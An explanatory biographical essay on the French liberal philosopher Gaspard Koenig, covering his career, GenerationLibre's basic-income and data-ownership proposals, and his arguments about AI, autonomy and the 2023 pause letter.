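# Gaspard Koenig: philosopher, founder of GenerationLibre and writer on artificial intelligence

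## Who is Gaspard Koenig, and what did he do before founding a think tank?

Gaspard Koenig (born 1982, also spelled Kœnig) is a French philosopher, novelist and newspaper columnist. He writes as a classical liberal, holding that the state exists to protect individual freedom in both private life and the economy. In 2013 he founded a think tank, GenerationLibre, and in 2019 he published a book on artificial intelligence, *La fin de l'individu* ("The End of the Individual"). Worldcrunch's podcast *Paris Calling* introduced him as a former presidential candidate who keeps horses on a small farm in Normandy.

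Koenig trained in philosophy, and he asks whether people who let software recommend, sort and write for them still decide anything themselves. He worries that they could lose what he calls autonomy, the capacity to deliberate and choose, including the freedom to choose badly. The news site Worldcrunch runs his columns in English. One begins with a routine update of Microsoft Word, after which he found Microsoft's Copilot chatbot offering to write for him.

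Not everyone agrees that Koenig is a philosopher. The Institut Diderot, a French think tank, called him one without reservation when it introduced Koenig (2026), the printed version of his November 2024 talk on nature and liberty. *Vive l'arbitre libre*, a review of his AI book in Le Quotidien du Médecin, calls the claim a little irritating because the book belongs to the tradition of the French essay. The review adds that Koenig claims descent from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century author of *Democracy in America*, but looks more like a distant cousin of Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, who created the news magazine *L'Express*. The complaint concerns how Koenig writes, though his schooling in philosophy was about as thorough as the French state offers.

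### Education

France trains many of its academics and teachers outside the ordinary universities, in small state schools called écoles normales supérieures (ENS). After secondary school, candidates usually spend two years in preparatory classes at certain lycées and then sit a competitive entrance examination. Those who get in, called *normaliens*, receive a salary from the state and owe it ten years of service, including their years of study.

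Many of them go on to take the agrégation, the competitive examination that recruits teachers. Each year the ministry fixes the number of posts in each subject, and a jury awards them to the highest-ranked candidates. Philosophy candidates write essays, with six or seven hours for each, and then take a series of oral exams. The state needs philosophy teachers because pupils in the general stream of the lycée study the subject in their final year.

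Koenig followed this route with one detour. BingeBooks' *Gaspard Koenig*, an author page on a site for readers, gives the fullest account of his education. He attended the Lycée Henri-IV, a Paris school famous for its preparatory classes, entered the "École normale supérieure lettres et sciences humaines" in 2002, studied at Columbia University in New York, and gained the agrégation in philosophy in 2004. The Portobello Bookshop's *Lowly Creatures*, a sales page for the English edition of one of his books, has the same biography word for word, so the two count as one source. Literary Bibliography's *Gaspard Koenig* gives his birth as 3 December 1982 at Neuilly, just outside Paris, which makes him nineteen on admission, the normal age for someone who went straight through the preparatory classes.

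If BingeBooks has the school's full name right, Koenig attended an ENS in Lyon, a point that shorter biographies leave unclear. France had four ENS in 2002, and many French readers who see *normalien* with nothing added will think of the oldest and most prestigious, in the rue d'Ulm in Paris. The school "for letters and human sciences" was a separate institution that had moved from the Paris suburbs to Lyon in 2000. In 2010 it merged with the science ENS in the same city to form today's ENS de Lyon.

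Readers can easily get the mistaken impression that Koenig attended the Ecole Normale Supérieure in the rue d'Ulm. Initiative communiste, an activist site hostile to him, calls him a *normalien* without specifying which school he attended. *Governance*, GenerationLibre's page of staff biographies, lists only "the Ecole Normale Supérieure" for him, and introduces his successor as president, Monique Canto-Sperber, as a former director of the school in the rue d'Ulm.

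None of these biographies gives a degree or a year for Koenig's time at Columbia. If BingeBooks has the order right, he is unlikely to have spent much more than a year in New York, because only two academic years separate his admission from the agrégation and most candidates spend one of them preparing for the examination. The biographies also don't mention a doctorate, which an academic career in philosophy would normally require. But BingeBooks describes him as a teacher throughout his career, and in 2016 he was giving philosophy classes at Sciences Po, the Paris university for political studies.

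### The ministry and the bank

Koenig wrote speeches for Christine Lagarde when she was France's economy and finance minister. Speechwriting in a French ministry usually falls to one of the advisers in the minister's private office. Lagarde was minister from June 2007 until the summer of 2011, when she left to head the International Monetary Fund. Speakers Academy's *Gaspard Koenig*, a page from an agency that hires out speakers, states that he worked for her for two years. An agency's blurb is a weak source, but this one seems to date from close to the events, since the latest book it lists is a novel published around the time he founded GenerationLibre.

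The biographies do not specify which two years, but they must fall within Lagarde's four. According to GenerationLibre, he moved to London when the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) hired him. By June 2012 he was standing for election there as a London resident, so he had changed jobs by then, possibly well before.

The EBRD is a public bank whose shareholders are mostly governments. They set it up in 1991 to help the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe move from planned to market economies. It lends to businesses and buys stakes in them, chiefly in the private sector and in places where commercial banks are reluctant to invest. Unusually for a development bank, its charter commits it to working in countries that are committed to multiparty democracy and pluralism as well as to markets.

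BingeBooks says Koenig oversaw institutional affairs there, while Speakers Academy calls him a strategy adviser. These could be the same post or two successive ones.

He has said more about what he learned at the ministry. In a 2016 interview, *Gaspard Koenig*, the interviewer quoted, in French, an earlier remark in which Koenig said that working with Lagarde had shown him "the limits of the system's ability to change things". The interviewer did not say where the remark came from, and Koenig did not dispute it. Asked whether a think tank was also part of the same system, he discussed how one should be financed and how close it should be to the establishment.

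He made this brief remark after he had built an alternative, so hindsight may have influenced it. But it fits his candid description of his own abilities in the same conversation. Although he had written a finance minister's speeches and then advised a development bank, he said he was a professor of philosophy, not an economist. He approached each subject from theory and had to do extensive research to make up for his "technical illiteracy".

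### The first books

Koenig wrote throughout these years, starting with fiction. Lists of his work usually begin with *Octave avait vingt ans* (2004) and *Un baiser à la russe* (2006), though both dates still need to be checked against a library catalogue.

The Paris publisher Grasset released Koenig's 288-page essay *Les discrètes vertus de la corruption* ("The Discreet Virtues of Corruption") on 14 October 2009. The publisher's description opens by saying that corruption occurs in every period and every society, and provokes scandal and indignation each time. The title suggests that Koenig saw some good in a practice that is usually condemned. Lagarde was still minister that autumn, but the biographies don't give the dates that would show whether he was still writing her speeches.

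Grasset also published Koenig's novel about a French state bankruptcy, *La Nuit de la faillite*, which bibliographies generally date to 2013. Speakers Academy lists it without a year and under an English title, *The Night When France Went Bust*. The premise was topical because Greece had forced heavy losses on its private creditors in early 2012, and Standard & Poor's had taken away France's top credit rating that January. Koenig also knew the setting, having worked for the minister responsible for the French debt.

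Koenig's remaining book of the period is academic, at least in form. Initiative communiste lists *Leçons sur la philosophie de Gilles Deleuze*, which the educational publisher Ellipses issued in 2013 with the subtitle "A Kantian system. An anarcho-capitalist politics." Deleuze (1925–1995) was a French philosopher whom most readers place on the radical left. Anarcho-capitalism is the doctrine that private property and contract could replace the state altogether. Finding anarcho-capitalism in Deleuze is a provocation, and it shows the same taste for taking the unexpected side of an argument that Koenig showed in his book on corruption.

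Deleuze's philosophy also posed a problem for Koenig's liberalism. In the 2016 interview, Koenig explained that the individual is the absolute reference point for a liberal. Deleuze treats the individual as a mere product of deeper currents, and if he is right, it is unclear whose autonomy a liberal is defending. Koenig admitted that he read Deleuze with "the same fascination and repulsion" each time and did not know what to make of him. For the time being, he would work on making the individual autonomous, which he thought was enough to do.

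### The 2012 election

In June 2012 French citizens living abroad elected their own members of the National Assembly for the first time, filling eleven seats that each covered a group of countries. Koenig stood in the third constituency, northern Europe, which covered the United Kingdom, Ireland, and the Nordic and Baltic countries. Four fifths of its registered voters lived in the United Kingdom, which is why BBC News titled its article *Why are the French getting an 'MP for London'?* (2012). The political scientist Philippe Marlière told the BBC that such a member could help expatriates who had trouble with schools, pensions, taxes or health care in their host country.

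BBC News listed Koenig as the "Liberal Democratic" candidate, which is almost certainly its translation of Parti libéral démocrate, a small classical liberal party. He came sixth of twenty-one candidates, with 801 of the 18,190 valid votes. The official *Rapport du Directeur des Français à l'étranger et de l'administration consulaire* (2012) gives these figures, with each candidate's total by country but no party labels.

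| Candidate | Party, as BBC News gave it | Votes, first round | Share | Votes in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelle Lemaire | Socialist Party | 5,486 | 30.2% | 3,809 |
| Emmanuelle Savarit | UMP | 3,934 | 21.6% | 3,033 |
| Olivier Cadic | Centrist Alliance | 2,063 | 11.3% | 1,909 |
| Olivier Bertin | Green Party | 1,877 | 10.3% | 1,163 |
| Yannick Naud | Democratic Movement | 1,126 | 6.2% | 666 |
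| Gaspard Koenig | Liberal Democratic | 801 | 4.4% | 635 |

He did best in the United Kingdom, where he lived, taking 4.8 per cent and finishing 31 votes behind Naud, the candidate of an established centrist party. In the other nine countries together he won 166 votes, or 3.3 per cent. Turnout was low, at about one in five registered voters, and most voted online.

The French state refunds part of a candidate's campaign spending only above 5 per cent of the valid vote, and Koenig fell 109 votes short. Lemaire beat Savarit in the second round two weeks later with 54.8 per cent. Savarit's party, the UMP, was the centre-right party of President Nicolas Sarkozy, in whose government Lagarde had served, so Koenig had stood against his former minister's political camp. Two centrists also ran and finished ahead of him, which left little room for a separate liberal candidate.

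He turned thirty that December. Talking in 2016 about how dull office work is, he mentioned in passing "people like you and I who at 30 decide to leave our respective offices". If he meant the age literally, he left the bank between the end of 2012 and the end of 2013, the year he founded GenerationLibre.

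## What is GenerationLibre, and what did Koenig use it for?

Koenig founded GenerationLibre in 2013 as a non-profit association. He wanted it to turn a political philosophy into proposals detailed enough for a government to adopt. He put most of his own effort into two of them, a basic income and a property right in personal data.

### "Live and let live"

In the founding statement on GenerationLibre's website, Koenig writes that he discovered liberalism by reading philosophers, many of them French. He argues that individual freedom is indivisible, so a liberal who defends it in the economy must also defend it in politics and private life. The think tank accordingly worked on surrogacy and free schools as well as corporate incentives, and in 2019 it proposed abolishing the share of an estate that French law reserves for the children.

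In the 2016 interview, Koenig summed up his outlook as "live and let live". He thought that the state, if people need one at all, exists to help individuals become autonomous and should not promote values of its own. Even though many people value work, for example, he did not think the law should treat it as a duty.

Koenig wanted a powerful but distant state, preferably a European one, to guarantee the rule of law, competition, policing and diplomacy, and to leave the rest to groups that people form for themselves. Both of his main proposals require such a state to collect the tax and enforce the property right.

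The founding statement also calls on liberals to fight rents, which in economics are incomes people get from a protected position rather than from producing anything. Koenig had private rents in mind as well as public ones. He was proud that GenerationLibre had written about the oligopoly of the French banks, which he said no other think tank in the country could do.

His book on Gilles Deleuze is hard to reconcile with this. Deleuze described capitalism as a release of flows that state institutions can no longer contain, and he contrasted the tree, with its trunk and branches, with the rhizome, a root system that spreads sideways and has no centre. Koenig drew a free-market conclusion from these ideas. A hostile article on the site Initiative communiste quotes him asking what could be more rhizomatic than the financial markets, and calling for bridges between the French postmodernists and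 the libertarians of Chicago.

This reading gives him an argument for markets that differs from the usual liberal argument that markets let individuals act on their own choices. In 2016 he raised the question of whether to extend the idea of autonomy beyond the individual, and said that the ultimate step would be to abolish the individual as a reference point. Both of his big policy proposals, however, treat the individual as the basic unit.

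### Principles first, experts second

Koenig described the think tank's method as top-down. He began with the philosophical principle, brought in specialists to work out the law, the costs and the technology, and then took the result to the media. He turned to politicians last, because he believed that a think tank had to change public opinion, which he called the "climate of opinion" after the economist Friedrich Hayek, before it could affect policy. He thought a proposal had to respect economic and legal constraints but could ignore political ones and leave politicians to deal with those.

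Koenig thought the method had worked for basic income. French campaigners had promoted the idea for forty years, and by 2016 the prime minister was discussing it. Koenig acknowledged that GenerationLibre could claim only part of the credit.

According to its *Rapport d'activité 2019*, GenerationLibre had five permanent staff, 340 donors and a budget of €270,024, and it refused public subsidies and commissions from companies. The report gives the average donation as €100, but the budget comes to almost €800 per donor. Unless each donor gave about eight times that year, a minority of large gifts must have supplied most of the money. One patron also provided the offices. GenerationLibre therefore had better grounds for claiming independence from the state than from its richest supporters.

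### The Liber

The Liber is a basic income in the form of a tax credit. Koenig took the mechanism from the American economist Milton Friedman, who called it a negative income tax. Everyone pays the same percentage of their income in tax, starting with the first euro, and everyone has the same fixed sum deducted from the bill. If the sum is larger than the bill, the state pays the difference in cash.

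Koenig and de Basquiat (2014), in *LIBER, un revenu de liberté pour tous*, worked out a version for France. Marc de Basquiat is an economist who wrote his doctoral thesis on modelling a universal allowance for the country. The book sets the credit at €450 a month for an adult and €225 for a child, and the tax at 23 per cent of all income. A single adult's monthly balance is therefore 450 − 0.23 × income, which reaches zero at about €1,957.

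| Monthly income | Tax at 23% | Credit | Balance | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | €450 | receives €450 | €450 |
| €1,000 | €230 | €450 | receives €220 | €1,220 |
| €1,957 | €450 | €450 | zero | €1,957 |
| €3,000 | €690 | €450 | pays €240 | €2,760 |

Under the Liber, someone who earned an extra euro would always keep 77 cents of it, so nobody would lose money by taking a job. Under many means-tested benefits, people can lose almost as much in support as they gain in pay. The Liber would replace family allowances, an employment bonus and the RSA, France's minimum-income benefit. The new tax would replace income tax, corporation tax and the CSG, a general social levy. Koenig and de Basquiat calculated that just over half the population would receive more than it paid, and a quarter would pay more than it received.

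Koenig cared at least as much about how people would get the money as about the amount. Claimants of the RSA have to fill in intrusive forms and prove their circumstances. In *LIBER, un revenu de liberté pour tous*, the second volume of the study, De Basquiat (2017) describes court cases in which officials counted the toothbrushes in a claimant's bathroom to find out whether the claimant lived with a partner. He also cites an official estimate that 68 per cent of those entitled to one part of the benefit never claimed it. A payment that depends only on income needs no such forms or checks. In his foreword to that volume, Koenig wrote that a basic income gives people "the power to say no, and the right to say yes".

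The philosophical case shifted between the two volumes, from treating the money as relief for the poor to treating it as something the state owed everyone. In 2014 Koenig and de Basquiat rejected the eighteenth-century radical Thomas Paine's argument that everyone has a right to compensation for the loss of a natural share in the earth. They preferred Friedman's idea of a safety net, and they placed the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs among the thinkers who challenge private property. By 2017 Paine had become the main reference, and Koenig called Van Parijs his mentor on the subject in the foreword.

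De Basquiat also raised the adult credit to €480 and split the children's credit by age, with €270 for those between 14 and 18 and €200 for younger children. The tax stayed at 23 per cent, but corporation tax now remained alongside it, and a separate health levy took another 13 per cent of income. In his simulation, the poorest fifth of families gained over €100 a month on average and the richest tenth lost €386. The main losers were pensioners on middle or high incomes. Both sets of amounts are in de Basquiat and Koenig (2014), a reissue of the first volume with an updated summary.

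Critics asked whether employers would cut wages by the amount of the basic income, and an interviewer put this to Koenig in 2016, citing an article by Nicolas Colin. Koenig conceded that it could happen to low-skilled workers but said they would also gain bargaining power, because nobody would need a job to survive. De Basquiat gives the example of someone who cleans the toilets on ferries for €8 an hour. If that person could afford to refuse, the employer would have to raise the pay or improve the job.

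The reply is weaker for people who already draw the RSA. Koenig himself said that France already paid out the money through other schemes and that the economic balance would not change. Existing claimants would escape the checks but would be little better able to turn down a bad job. The people who gained bargaining power would mainly be those with no such income floor, such as young adults excluded from the RSA and people who never apply for it. Koenig also opposes the minimum wage, the most direct protection against the pay cuts Colin feared.

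Unlike many supporters of basic income in Silicon Valley, Koenig did not base his case on automation. He expected salaried employment to decline and more people to live on incomes that vary from month to month, but he doubted that work itself would disappear. He admitted that the Liber would fail if it did, because there would be no incomes left to tax.

De Basquiat defended the idea in early 2017 in *Comment financer le revenu universel ?*, a reply to a critic who had called basic income unrealistic. In May 2020 he and Koenig joined the member of parliament Valérie Petit in an appeal for a universal income built into the income tax, now called a *socle citoyen*, or "citizen's base". According to GenerationLibre's *Socle citoyen* (2020), forty-five parliamentarians signed up to it.

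### A property right in personal data

GenerationLibre published its first report on data ownership in January 2018. Koenig wrote the introduction, which appeared in English that April in *My data are mine* (2018), by Léger, Landreau and colleagues. He begins with the terms and conditions that people accept without reading. He quotes an estimate that an American would need 76 days to read a year's worth of them. People receive free services and give up control of their data, a deal he calls the "Softian bargain", a cross between software and Faust.

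Koenig lists five one-sided clauses in this bargain. Under the cultural clause, people see more and more of what they already like and less of anything else. Under the social clause, they come to depend on platforms that impose their own norms, as when Facebook banned nudity even in a painting by Courbet. The economic clause sets every user's value at zero, although some produce far more data than others. Under the political clause, people can still disconnect today, but a government might one day make smart meters or health bracelets compulsory for the public good. The legal clause leaves them with little privacy, since any start-up can buy a file on their tastes, travels and love life.

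To compare the remedies, Koenig borrowed the image of an overgrazed common pasture. The state could nationalise the pasture through an agency that pooled everyone's data and licensed companies to use it, but he thought this would give the state far too much control. It could instead regulate the shepherds by granting users rights over their data, such as consent and the right to move it to another service. The European Union chose this approach with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Koenig feared that the GDPR would bring endless litigation and slow innovation while still leaving users unpaid. He preferred to divide the pasture into plots by making each person the legal owner of their data, in addition to the rights that regulation already gave them.

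An owner could then decide separately what to do with each kind of data. Koenig's example is a person who donates health data to researchers, sells shopping data, and pays for a map service with money to keep location data private.

The Conseil d'État, which is France's highest administrative court and also advises the government, had rejected data ownership in 2014. It objected that the state would be giving up the logic of protecting the individual. Koenig read a familiar legal doctrine into this: nobody can trade in persons, so nobody should trade in the data that come from them. He made four replies:

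- Companies already earn huge profits from personal data, so fairness requires them to share the proceeds with the people who supply it.
- Ownership is mainly a means of control, and an owner can refuse to sell. People can only truly give away what belongs to them.
- A mature society should trust citizens to use their data sensibly instead of supervising them.
- Modern freedom rests on John Locke's principle that each person owns himself.

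Koenig then tried to avoid the dispute by suggesting that the law could treat data as separate from the person, as it already treats ideas under intellectual property. This would make the proposal easier to accept, but he did not keep to it. In 2016 he had admitted that owning one's data leads to owning one's body. When the head of France's data protection authority warned him that people would end up selling their kidneys, he answered that the boundary between a person and what comes from that person is hard to draw, and that his own labour comes from him too.

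Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the radio station Skyrock, made a more damaging objection in a debate with Koenig at the Institut Diderot, which the institute published as *Données personnelles* (Bellanger and Koenig, 2018). Bellanger had once favoured data ownership, but he changed his mind because almost no data concern only one person. Someone who sells their address book, for example, also sells other people's details. He compared personal data to a ball of wool, in which pulling one end unravels the rest. He also argued that free sale would end in monopoly, because each new piece of data is worth most to the company that already holds the most.

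Koenig replied that technology would eventually separate each person's share. For example, software might recognise each face in a group photograph and let each person decide whether to be identified and whether to be paid. On monopoly, he argued that owners who could withdraw their data would create competition from below.

His first answer covers the address book, where the other people are at least identifiable, but not another of Bellanger's examples, in which volunteers let researchers compare their supermarket receipts with their rates of colon cancer. An insurer could use the resulting pattern to charge more to a stranger who buys the same food. The stranger is not in the volunteers' data and has no share to withhold, so no property right would help. Bellanger's picture of people as points in a network is also rather close to the Deleuzian one that Koenig had found hard to reconcile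 with liberalism.

In the debate, Koenig had no objection to a set of basic rights that nobody could sell, and he agreed with John Stuart Mill that a person cannot sell the power to consent. He also anticipated the complaint that only the rich could afford privacy. His answer was the universal income, which makes the two proposals parts of one scheme, since the Liber is supposed to ensure that people who sell their data do so by choice.

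A second report, *Aux data, citoyens !* by Leger and Bentata, followed in September 2019. Syntec Numérique, the trade association of French digital companies, supported its publication without endorsing its conclusions, as the report discloses on an opening page. The activity report for that year contains a pledge to take no company commissions and mentions the study, but not Syntec's support. Paying towards a publication is different from commissioning one, but the industry had an obvious interest in the subject.

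Under Leger and Bentata's proposal, every online service would first have to let users choose between handing over their data, paying money and seeing many untargeted advertisements. The price would show people what their data were worth. Later, each person would keep all their data in a digital wallet and decide who could see which parts.

They acknowledged that people might find so many contracts tiresome and hand the job to intermediaries, which would leave them as passive as before. A deeper problem was deciding what counts as personal data, because the companies themselves generate the records of what people click on and buy. If the law left those records out, ownership would change very little, and if it included them, the companies' business model would stop working. The sums at stake for each person were also modest. Koenig had ended his introduction by looking forward to the day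 when Facebook would pay its users, but Leger and Bentata put its advertising revenue at €32 a year for each European user.

GenerationLibre says its data ownership proposal made more political progress than any other it put forward in those years. The UDI, a centre-right party, included the idea in its programme for the 2019 European elections, and the think tank's staff presented it to European Commission officials that December.

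### After Koenig

Maxime Sbaihi became director in 2018, and Koenig later handed the presidency to the philosopher Monique Canto-Sperber. GenerationLibre gives no date for the handover, but she was not on the board in 2019 and was president by June 2025.

That month the think tank announced an entirely new team under the political scientist Kevin Brookes, its former head of research. In GenerationLibre's *Une nouvelle équipe pour un nouveau souffle libéral* (2025), the team promised a "popular liberalism" for people who feel crushed by rules and taxes, and a break with the ivory-tower model of think tanks. It planned to mobilise supporters from below, and listed artificial intelligence, collaborative production and digital campaigns among its tools.

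Members elected the economist Nathalie Janson president on 9 December 2025. She works on monetary policy, banking regulation and cryptocurrencies. GenerationLibre's *Nathalie Janson, élue Présidente de Génération Libre* (2025) names six other board members, including Sbaihi, but not Koenig. In August 2026 GenerationLibre (2026) published proposals for freeing business from regulation, which open with a defence of *Enrichissez-vous* ("Get rich"), the slogan attributed to the nineteenth-century statesman François Guizot.

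## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence, and what did he argue?

Koenig worried about software before he took up artificial intelligence. In his 2015 essay *Le révolutionnaire, l'expert et le geek* ("The Revolutionary, the Expert and the Geek"), he warned that people could gradually lose their freedom as digital services adapted to each of them and made society run ever more smoothly.

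### An objection from Google

The journalist who interviewed Koenig in 2016 had already put this warning to Fabien Curto Millet, Google's director of economics, who dismissed it. According to the interview, Curto Millet said that even if Google always recommended exactly the book a reader was looking for, the reader could still ask for books outside their usual interests. Koenig allowed that this might be true of books. But he thought he probably wouldn't be free to choose a car without GPS once cars drove themselves, because his choice would make things worse for everyone else on the road. He also asked whether he could still refuse to hand over his health data.

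A reader with odd tastes doesn't affect other people, but a driver outside the system slows them down, and a patient who withholds data may hold up research. Other people therefore have a reason to insist that drivers and patients take part, and Koenig was right that Curto Millet's example left such cases out. But Koenig also changed the subject, because Curto Millet was answering the fear that good recommendations make people passive, not the fear that society will oblige everyone to take part in its systems.

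He blamed utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right choice is the one that produces the most total well-being, even if some people lose by it. Big data, he said, lets planners find the best solution for a whole group and eliminate whatever lies at the margins. He associated this approach with Jeremy Bentham, the doctrine's founder, and said he much preferred John Stuart Mill, who was also a utilitarian but put individual liberty first in politics. Koenig wanted to protect a "right to err", and acknowledged that if people could keep their data to themselves, researchers might find fewer vaccines and traffic might flow less well.

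In 2016 Koenig still expected a good deal from technology. He liked "liquid democracy", in which voters can delegate their vote on each subject and take it back when they wish. When an interviewer suggested that computers might now gather enough information for a government to plan an economy, he answered that Hayek's arguments against planning were still valid, and that China would stop developing once it had caught up industrially unless it liberalised its politics.

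### The journey

Koenig (2019), in *La fin de l'individu*, a 400-page book published on 11 September 2019, recounts a world tour on which he met more than 120 professors, entrepreneurs, politicians, economists and artists, and one magician. The sociologist Ivan Napreenko interviewed him about the book for ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, which published the interview on 9 October 2023. Napreenko, in *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*, counts 125 interviews and says Koenig travelled to Cambridge, Oxford, four American cities and Washington, then Shanghai, Beijing, Tel Aviv, Copenhagen and Paris.

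Napreenko dates the journey to 2019, but it may well have begun earlier. Enjalbert (2019) wrote about the book in *Philosophie* magazine on 20 August 2019, and said that Koenig had set out when he was barely back from travelling for a previous book, published in 2018. The interviews must therefore have taken place between 2018 and the first half of 2019. A journey entirely within 2019 would have left him very little time to write 400 pages, though he told Napreenko that he spent only a few months on the topic.

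He did not much enjoy dealing with people in the field. He said that they gave him as little time as they could, and that reaching anyone at Google required many layers of approval. He considered this secrecy a problem for democracy, because the public has a right to know what goes on inside the company that supplies its search results.

### How the individual ends

Koenig started from the ideas of Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Homo Deus*. Harari thinks that free will is an illusion and that algorithms may come to know people better than they know themselves. His own example, repeated in Le Quotidien du Médecin's review, is that AI would have helped him discover his homosexuality sooner and spared him much torment. This example is hard for Koenig to answer, because the algorithm would have told Harari something true and important about himself. According to the review,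 Koenig responds by defending chance, without which people only repeat themselves, and the deliberation that a comfortable recommendation replaces.

The fullest summary of the book's reasoning is IRDT's *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l‘individu*, an unsigned review from an institute for law and digitalisation at the University of Trier, probably written by Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, a law professor there. Koenig begins with psychologists, economists and neuroscientists, who have weakened the idea of free will and portrayed people as creatures that others can, and perhaps should, steer. The usual tool is the nudge, a design that steers people's choices without forbidding any option. Companies can use AI to nudge people on a large scale, so that they serve the utilitarian good of the whole without being forced.

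Koenig calls the result a society of the turnstile. As Enjalbert explains it, people pass through one gate after another, giving up a choice each time, "dazed by comfort and efficiency". This matters for institutions as well as character, because free will justifies individual rights, markets, the vote and criminal punishment. Koenig also found it odd that Silicon Valley was doing the damage, since its entrepreneurs are among the loudest defenders of liberalism.

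He then imitated Tocqueville, who had gone through the institutions of American life asking what democracy did to each. The reviewer for IRDT lists what Koenig expected AI to do:

| Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|
| Art without artists | Works appear without anyone's creative effort |
| Science without causes | If software finds the correlations, nobody needs a theory |
| An economy without a market | An algorithm allocates resources |
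| Law without responsible people | Automatic enforcement makes respect for the law unnecessary |
| A society without prejudices or traditions | Algorithms neutralise them |
| Rights without democracy | Silicon Valley despises slow institutions and procedures |
| Philosophy without a subject, theology without God | Both become obsolete |

Only someone who already shares Koenig's view would see some of these as losses. Many readers would be glad to live without prejudices, so his objection has to be that software would remove them without people reconsidering them.

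The missing subject in the last row comes from Gilles Deleuze. Koenig borrowed his word "dividual" for a person whom data systems have split into separate sets of coordinates, one for each system that uses their data. The end of the individual had partly appealed to Koenig in 2016, but he now used the idea to describe what was going wrong.

### China, Europe and the United States

In the geopolitical chapter, Koenig traces each region's attitude to AI to an old tradition. He argues that China, following Confucius, embraces the technology however much freedom it loses. Europe, influenced by the Stoics, loves freedom but is so hostile to technology that Koenig calls its attitude suicidal. The Protestant United States takes a middle course.

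He went further with Napreenko, saying that Westerners descend from Socrates, who opposed authority, while Confucius served it as an official and advised his king on harmony. Engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba who share data with the police therefore see nothing wrong in it, he said. This is a very broad generalisation, and he also wrongly made the two men contemporaries, when Confucius died about a decade before Socrates was born. Koenig admitted that he found the Chinese confidence contagious, and he had seen Europeans in China come to accept facial-recognition cameras in schools. Tocqueville had gone to the United States to see how democracy would work, and Koenig thought that anyone who wanted to see a society governed by AI now had to go to China.

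By 2023 he had also retreated from his defence of Hayek. He told Napreenko that with AI, more competition means less efficiency, because a monopoly that pools everyone's data learns more from it, as the Chinese giants do. He still wanted competition, but as a part of personal freedom for which people should be willing to accept less efficiency. A liberal who accepts this argument can no longer promise that free markets will also make people richer than the alternative.

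### Five people on a ladder

Koenig used the example of a ladder to explain his objection to utilitarianism to Napreenko. Five people stand on the fifth rung, and four of them can move up to the seventh if the other drops to the third. This would raise the average height from 5 to 6.2, so a system built to raise the average will do it, leaving one person two rungs lower.

The winners could compensate the loser. If each of them gave up half a rung to the fifth person, that person would be back at 5 and the other four would stand at 6.5. Koenig's complaint is that the average is the same whether or not they do. He believed that navigation apps already send some drivers on slower routes to improve traffic as a whole. He gave no evidence for this, and a company whose app regularly made customers late would soon lose them to a rival.

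The ladder also leads to the main objection to the book. The reviewer for IRDT, who called the book the most stimulating work on the subject they had read, asked whether Koenig's real target was utilitarianism. Many AI applications rest on utilitarianism, but AI does not have to, since a dictator could use it for his own ends and, the reviewer hoped, so could a free person. Engineers could also write a program that refuses any move that leaves someone on a lower rung.

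Koenig ought to accept this, because he says technology is neutral. He told Napreenko that AI as such is not the threat, and that people used even the first farming tools for different political projects, with some communities settling and others remaining nomadic. When Napreenko objected that ideology had influenced AI's development from early on, Koenig replied that only particular commercial uses carry an ideology. His example was a film projector he had bought, which showed only Netflix, Google Play and YouTube and made him sign in to Google first.

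Yet in the same conversation he agreed with the investor Peter Thiel that AI is "a communist thing". If AI works better the more data one organisation holds, the technology itself favours concentration, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. Koenig's claim that AI is neutral is more convincing if it means that societies can still refuse or redirect a technology, as they have with human cloning, than if it means that the technology favours no particular outcome.

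### Taking the choices back

In *La fin de l'individu*, Koenig followed the American philosopher Daniel Dennett in taking the compatibilist view that people can be free even if everything they do has a cause. He reversed the French term for free will, *libre arbitre*, to make *arbitre libre*, which emphasises judging for oneself. In Enjalbert's summary, people are free in this sense when they know what influences them, decide in advance where AI may guide them and by what principles, and can recognise the result as what they intended.

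One of his examples is a reader who draws up the list of books on which a shop's software bases its suggestions. Curto Millet had said something very similar in 2016. Koenig had by then added that, for such a choice to be real, people would need to own their data, be technically able to move it elsewhere, and have enough time, money and skill to keep making decisions. He also wanted a "right to wander" off the path an algorithm recommends, and called for a European manifesto to defend it.

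Koenig has turned off all notifications, switches his phone off while he writes in the morning, and does not use geolocation. Before going somewhere unfamiliar, he tries to memorise the route on Google Maps. But he is happy to let AI identify plants from their leaves, because it answers a question he has asked without influencing what he wants. He calls this discipline "2.0 Stoicism" and cites Montaigne, who fought his own craving for news.

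In a column that Worldcrunch summarises in English, Koenig compares social media to an addictive and harmful drug and argues for a law banning it for anyone under 16. This need not contradict his defence of the freedom to choose badly, since Mill also excluded children from that freedom. But the comparison with a drug supports more restriction than Koenig wants, because addiction weakens adults' judgement too. His argument about inequality is better. He told Napreenko that Silicon Valley founders keep their own children away from screens, while working-class children have smartphones from the age of two and no limits on video games.

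### ChatGPT and the pause letter

Koenig wrote in 2019 that AI threatened neither humanity's survival nor people's jobs, and he still held both opinions after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. On jobs, he pointed out to Napreenko that chess is more popular than ever, although machines have long beaten the best players. He thought the only jobs at risk were those that people already did like machines. The chess comparison is weak, because people play and watch chess for its own sake, while employers pay translators for the result.

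In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Alliance VITA's *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments*. Koenig responded that spring in his column for the newspaper *Les Echos*. He said the signatories feared a conscious superintelligence that would escape its makers, which he called an old science fiction fantasy. To counter it, he cited the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who stresses how much human thinking depends on the body and its need to keep itself in balance. Koenig concluded that a machine without a body has no purposes and so could want neither good nor evil.

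This misses the argument he was attacking. He described Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, on whose work the letter drew, as astrophysicists with a taste for extreme scenarios. Bostrom is a philosopher, and his case does not depend on consciousness. Bostrom fears a system that very competently pursues a goal its makers gave it and does terrible damage along the way. People now give day-long tasks to software agents, which have no bodies and pursue those tasks whether or not they "want" anything. Koenig was also unfair to the signatories. In the autumn he told Napreenko that few of them were AI experts, but his own column had named Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most eminent researchers in the field.

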